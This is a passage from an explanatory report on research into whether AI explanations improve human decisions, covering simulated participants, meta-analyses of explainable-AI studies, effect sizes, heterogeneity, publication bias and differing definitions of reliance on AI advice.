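Suppose 200 people average 64%, while the model predicts 80% for them and 78% for the large sample. With λ = 1, subtracting the model's 16-point overestimate from 78% gives a corrected average of 62%. Researchers choose a smaller λ when the predictions are less informative. So far, the method has only modestly reduced the need for human data. In one study, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions.

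Neither computed scores nor simulated participants can establish whether an explanation helps people make better decisions. Even results from real people can reverse between a proxy task and the actual one, and a computed score is further removed from the actual decision than a proxy task is. Simulated participants also lack some of the habits that make explanations fail. For example, people often skip explanations when making decisions, but a language model processes the whole prompt every time. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't measure real trust, particularly among experts such as doctors, who are also the hardest participants to recruit.

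## What reviews of many studies show

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to settle whether an explanation helps. One remedy is a meta-analysis, which converts the results of studies of the same question to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise results.

### The average gain from explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study gave separate groups different kinds of help and scored their decisions as right or wrong. Haag left out experiments in which people predicted the AI's output, so the results concern actual tasks.

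Five percentage points may be a large gain on one task and a small one on another. Researchers therefore convert each result to an effect size:

effect size = (average with explanations − average without) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the group average. Haag used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations and corrects a slight overestimate in small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

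People who had an AI's advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people who had the advice alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). In the news-checking study, where the standard deviation of scores was 11 percentage points, these differences would be nearly 6 points and 1 point.

An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. The first apartment experiment, one of the larger ones, had about 250. An experiment that finds no significant benefit from explanations therefore usually can't rule out a gain of this size.

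Haag's earlier analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), covered 14 papers and also estimated the gain over AI advice alone at 0.09, but its interval included zero. The studies added in the later analysis made the estimate more precise but did not increase it.

### Weaker studies and larger gains

Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool from medical research. Its criteria include whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random, excluded participants afterwards, or reported only some of their results. Seventeen studies had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

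| Risk of bias | Gain from adding explanations to AI advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Without the studies at high risk of bias, the average gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (p = .06), so the evidence that explanations improve accuracy depends partly on the weakest studies. But only four studies are in the high-risk group, and the results for the other two groups overlap heavily, so the evidence for a steady trend across risk levels is weak. In the comparison with no help, studies with a low risk of bias showed larger gains than those with some concerns (0.62 and 0.37), though the difference was not significant.

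The type of explanation made no significant difference either. Compared with AI advice alone, the average gain was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

### When studies disagree

An average is most useful when the studies behind it found similar things. Researchers call differences between the studies' true effects heterogeneity. They often report it as I², the share of the variation between results that random sampling error does not explain:

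I² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q

Here k is the number of results, and Q is the sum of their squared distances from the average, each measured relative to that result's margin of error. If every study had the same true effect, Q would be about k − 1.

Haag's review included 68 results that compared explanations with AI advice alone, with a Q of 133.5. I² is therefore (133.5 − 67) ÷ 133.5, or 50%. I² is 86% for the comparison with no help, which makes sense because an accurate AI helps more than a mediocre one, with or without explanations.

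When Haag removed five unusual results from the comparison with AI advice alone, I² fell from 50% to 15% and the average gain hardly changed. Explanations may have had much the same small effect in most of the experiments. However, removing the most extreme results will make almost any set of studies look more consistent.

### People and AI against the better of the two

Haag's analysis does not show whether people with an AI's help did better than the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for studies that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, which described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes. There are more effect sizes than experiments because many experiments tested several kinds of help or used several measures.

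People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the stronger of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). If only measured performance mattered, an organisation would on average have done better to use the stronger one alone.

Explanations made no significant difference to this result. In the supplement to Vaccaro and colleagues' preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), the average is −0.25 for the 142 effect sizes with explanations and −0.21 for the 228 without. They suggest that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

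This comparison is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because Haag compared groups within the same experiment, who did the same task with the same AI. Vaccaro and colleagues mostly compared different experiments, and those with explanations may have had harder tasks or less accurate AIs. Still, any average benefit from explanations was small in both analyses.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

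Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. That would fit the bird result, but their analysis does not test this idea.

The results behind the average of −0.23 also varied widely (I² = 97.7%). Of the 315 effect sizes for accuracy in decision tasks, 140 (44%) were positive, meaning that people and AI together scored higher than either alone. The average therefore doesn't show that people and AI usually hinder each other.

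### Missing studies

Researchers can include a study in a meta-analysis only if they find it. If researchers and journals prefer to publish successes, the average effect will be too high, a problem known as publication bias. It affects small studies most. With 20 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant, but with 250 in each group, 0.18 is enough. So when non-significant results stay unpublished, the small studies that are published tend to show unusually large effects.

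Researchers look for this pattern by plotting each result against its precision and testing whether the plot is lopsided. Vaccaro and colleagues found a lopsided plot when comparing people using AI with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high. The plot was not noticeably lopsided when they compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. They suggest that researchers and journals care mainly about whether AI helps people, and so favor results showing that it does.

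Haag found no sign of publication bias in either comparison. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because these tests can miss bias. A lopsided plot of study results can also have causes other than publication bias, for example if small studies test more intensive kinds of help.

### Explanations with feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants usually had no chance to learn. The typical study had one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten papers included groups that got such feedback.

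When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.31. When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

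The idea is plausible, and the fraud analysts said they learn from feedback in their real job. But only 24 effect sizes came from groups with both explanations and feedback, and no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with feedback could differ in other ways too. For example, Bansal and colleagues, whose experiments are in the set, gave feedback after every answer, but they also chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, which makes it easier for a person and the AI together to do better than either alone. Berger and colleagues still got results in the same direction when they adjusted, one at a time, for the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined.

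They also classify 172 effect sizes as involving explanations, compared with 142 in Vaccaro and colleagues' original count. Anyone who builds on either figure should check how the researchers classified the studies.

### Explainability and trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Explainability therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust. The paper calls this correlation "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another, but it is weak on the scale the paper cites.

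This average is hard to interpret because the studies were so different. Sixty measured trust with questionnaires and 30 with methods such as interviews and observation. The systems ranged from simple decision trees to deep neural networks, and the explanations from charts to written stories. An estimated 78% of the variation in results came from differences between the studies rather than chance (I² = 78%).

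A correlation between explainability and trust can also come from two kinds of study that measure different things. In an experiment, researchers give explanations to only some people, so a difference in trust between the groups is an effect of the explanations. In a survey, people rate how explainable a system seems and how much they trust it. Someone who likes the system may rate it highly on both, even if its explanations had no effect on their trust.

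Averaging could also hide the ideal outcome, in which explanations raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones. If the correlation between explanations and trust were 0.3 for good systems and −0.3 for bad ones, and half of the studies used each kind, the average would be zero. A meta-analysis of trust would need to record how well each AI performed to show whether a higher average was an improvement.

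### How often researchers test explanations on people

All of these analyses cover the minority of studies that tested people. Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, a Croatian news report, describes a count by researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, who went through 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation, and 126, or 0.7%, backed their claims with tests on people. The researchers had expected 30 to 40%.

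The true share is probably higher. A review of healthcare alone found 82 papers with user studies that met strict criteria, and Rong and colleagues found 97 across the field, so a total of 126 in a decade looks low. Some papers on explainable AI deal with mathematical questions that need no participants. But even if the laboratory's search had missed nine out of ten papers with human tests, the share would be only about 7%.

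The healthcare review is Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They included only studies with a working AI and explanations generated by a computer. Their lists of what each study measured give these totals:

| Measured in the study | Studies (of 82) |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the system or its explanations | 33 |
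| Trust | 29 |
| Task performance | 23 |
| Performance and trust | 5 |
| Performance and understanding | 3 |
| Performance, trust and understanding | 2 |
| Reliance | 2 |

These counts are generous because they include studies in which the subject only came up in interviews. If researchers had chosen whether to cover performance and understanding independently of each other, about nine studies would have covered both, but only three did. Researchers who test whether explanations improve medical decisions mostly don't seem to ask whether doctors understand the explanations.

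The studies were also small, with an average of 34.5 participants. Of the 41 that were purely quantitative, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, too few to detect anything but a strong correlation. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also mapped 85 relations between measures, such as that between the difficulty of a case and a doctor's confidence. For quantitative studies they recorded only significant correlations, so the map can't show how often researchers looked for a relation and didn't find one.

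The 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants, but nearly all were lay people, whereas 75 of the 82 healthcare studies mainly involved people with medical training. Seven of the reliance experiments used a simulated AI. Sixteen measured accuracy and 13 measured over-reliance, but only four asked about understanding, and those four used ratings.

### One decision with three labels

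Studies also define reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies used the traditional rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two assessed whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful.

Suppose a loan officer first gives the wrong answer, then sees the AI's correct recommendation and switches to it. This is appropriate reliance under the traditional approach, correct AI reliance according to Schemmer and colleagues, and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third approach. Someone who collected over-reliance figures without checking the definitions could therefore count the same good decision as a success in one paper and a failure in another.

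### What an average hides

The AI's accuracy can determine whether an explanation seems to work. The written explanations in the melanoma experiment helped lay people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the explanations would raise people's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points over the prediction alone with an AI that was right 90% of the time, and lower it by 0.9 points with one that was right half the time. In a meta-analysis that recorded only overall accuracy, these results would appear to conflict. Haag wanted to examine influences such as the AI's accuracy and users' trust, but either too few studies reported them or they varied too little.

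The comparison group also affects how much an explanation can add. Haag's "AI advice alone" category includes some groups who saw only a prediction and others who also saw the AI's confidence. An explanation has more to add for the groups who saw only a prediction, because the others already have some guidance on when to doubt the AI.

Effect sizes also depend on how many cases each person judges. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some studies used as few as 15 images and others as many as 500. With only 15, luck makes people's scores vary more, so the same gain in accuracy produces a smaller effect size. Suppose people are right about 70% of the time and their underlying skill varies by 5 percentage points. A gain of 3 points would then be an effect of about 0.23 with 15 cases and 0.56 with 500. By convention, the first effect is small and the second is medium, although the explanation improved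 accuracy by the same amount.

### What common reporting would allow

Vaccaro and colleagues propose shared benchmark tasks, common rules for paying participants and an open database of experiments. They also want researchers to report how people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed, how long the tasks took and how serious different errors are. Berger and colleagues ask for data on every decision by every participant. They wanted to see whether people learned over time, but could obtain such data for only three studies.

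For each decision, the useful data are the person's first answer, if any, the AI's recommendation, the final answer, the correct answer, the time taken and what help the person saw. Anyone could use these to calculate reliance by any of the three definitions, separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, and estimate what results the same habits would produce with a better or worse AI. If each participant also had a comprehension score and a trust rating, a meta-analysis could test whether people who understood a system better made better decisions with it, which separate averages for performance and trust can't show.

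Sharing data would be difficult for studies like the one with fraud analysts, where the data belong to a company and concern real customers. Shared data also cannot show what participants understood if the study did not test it. In the healthcare review, 20 of the 23 studies that measured performance did not measure understanding.
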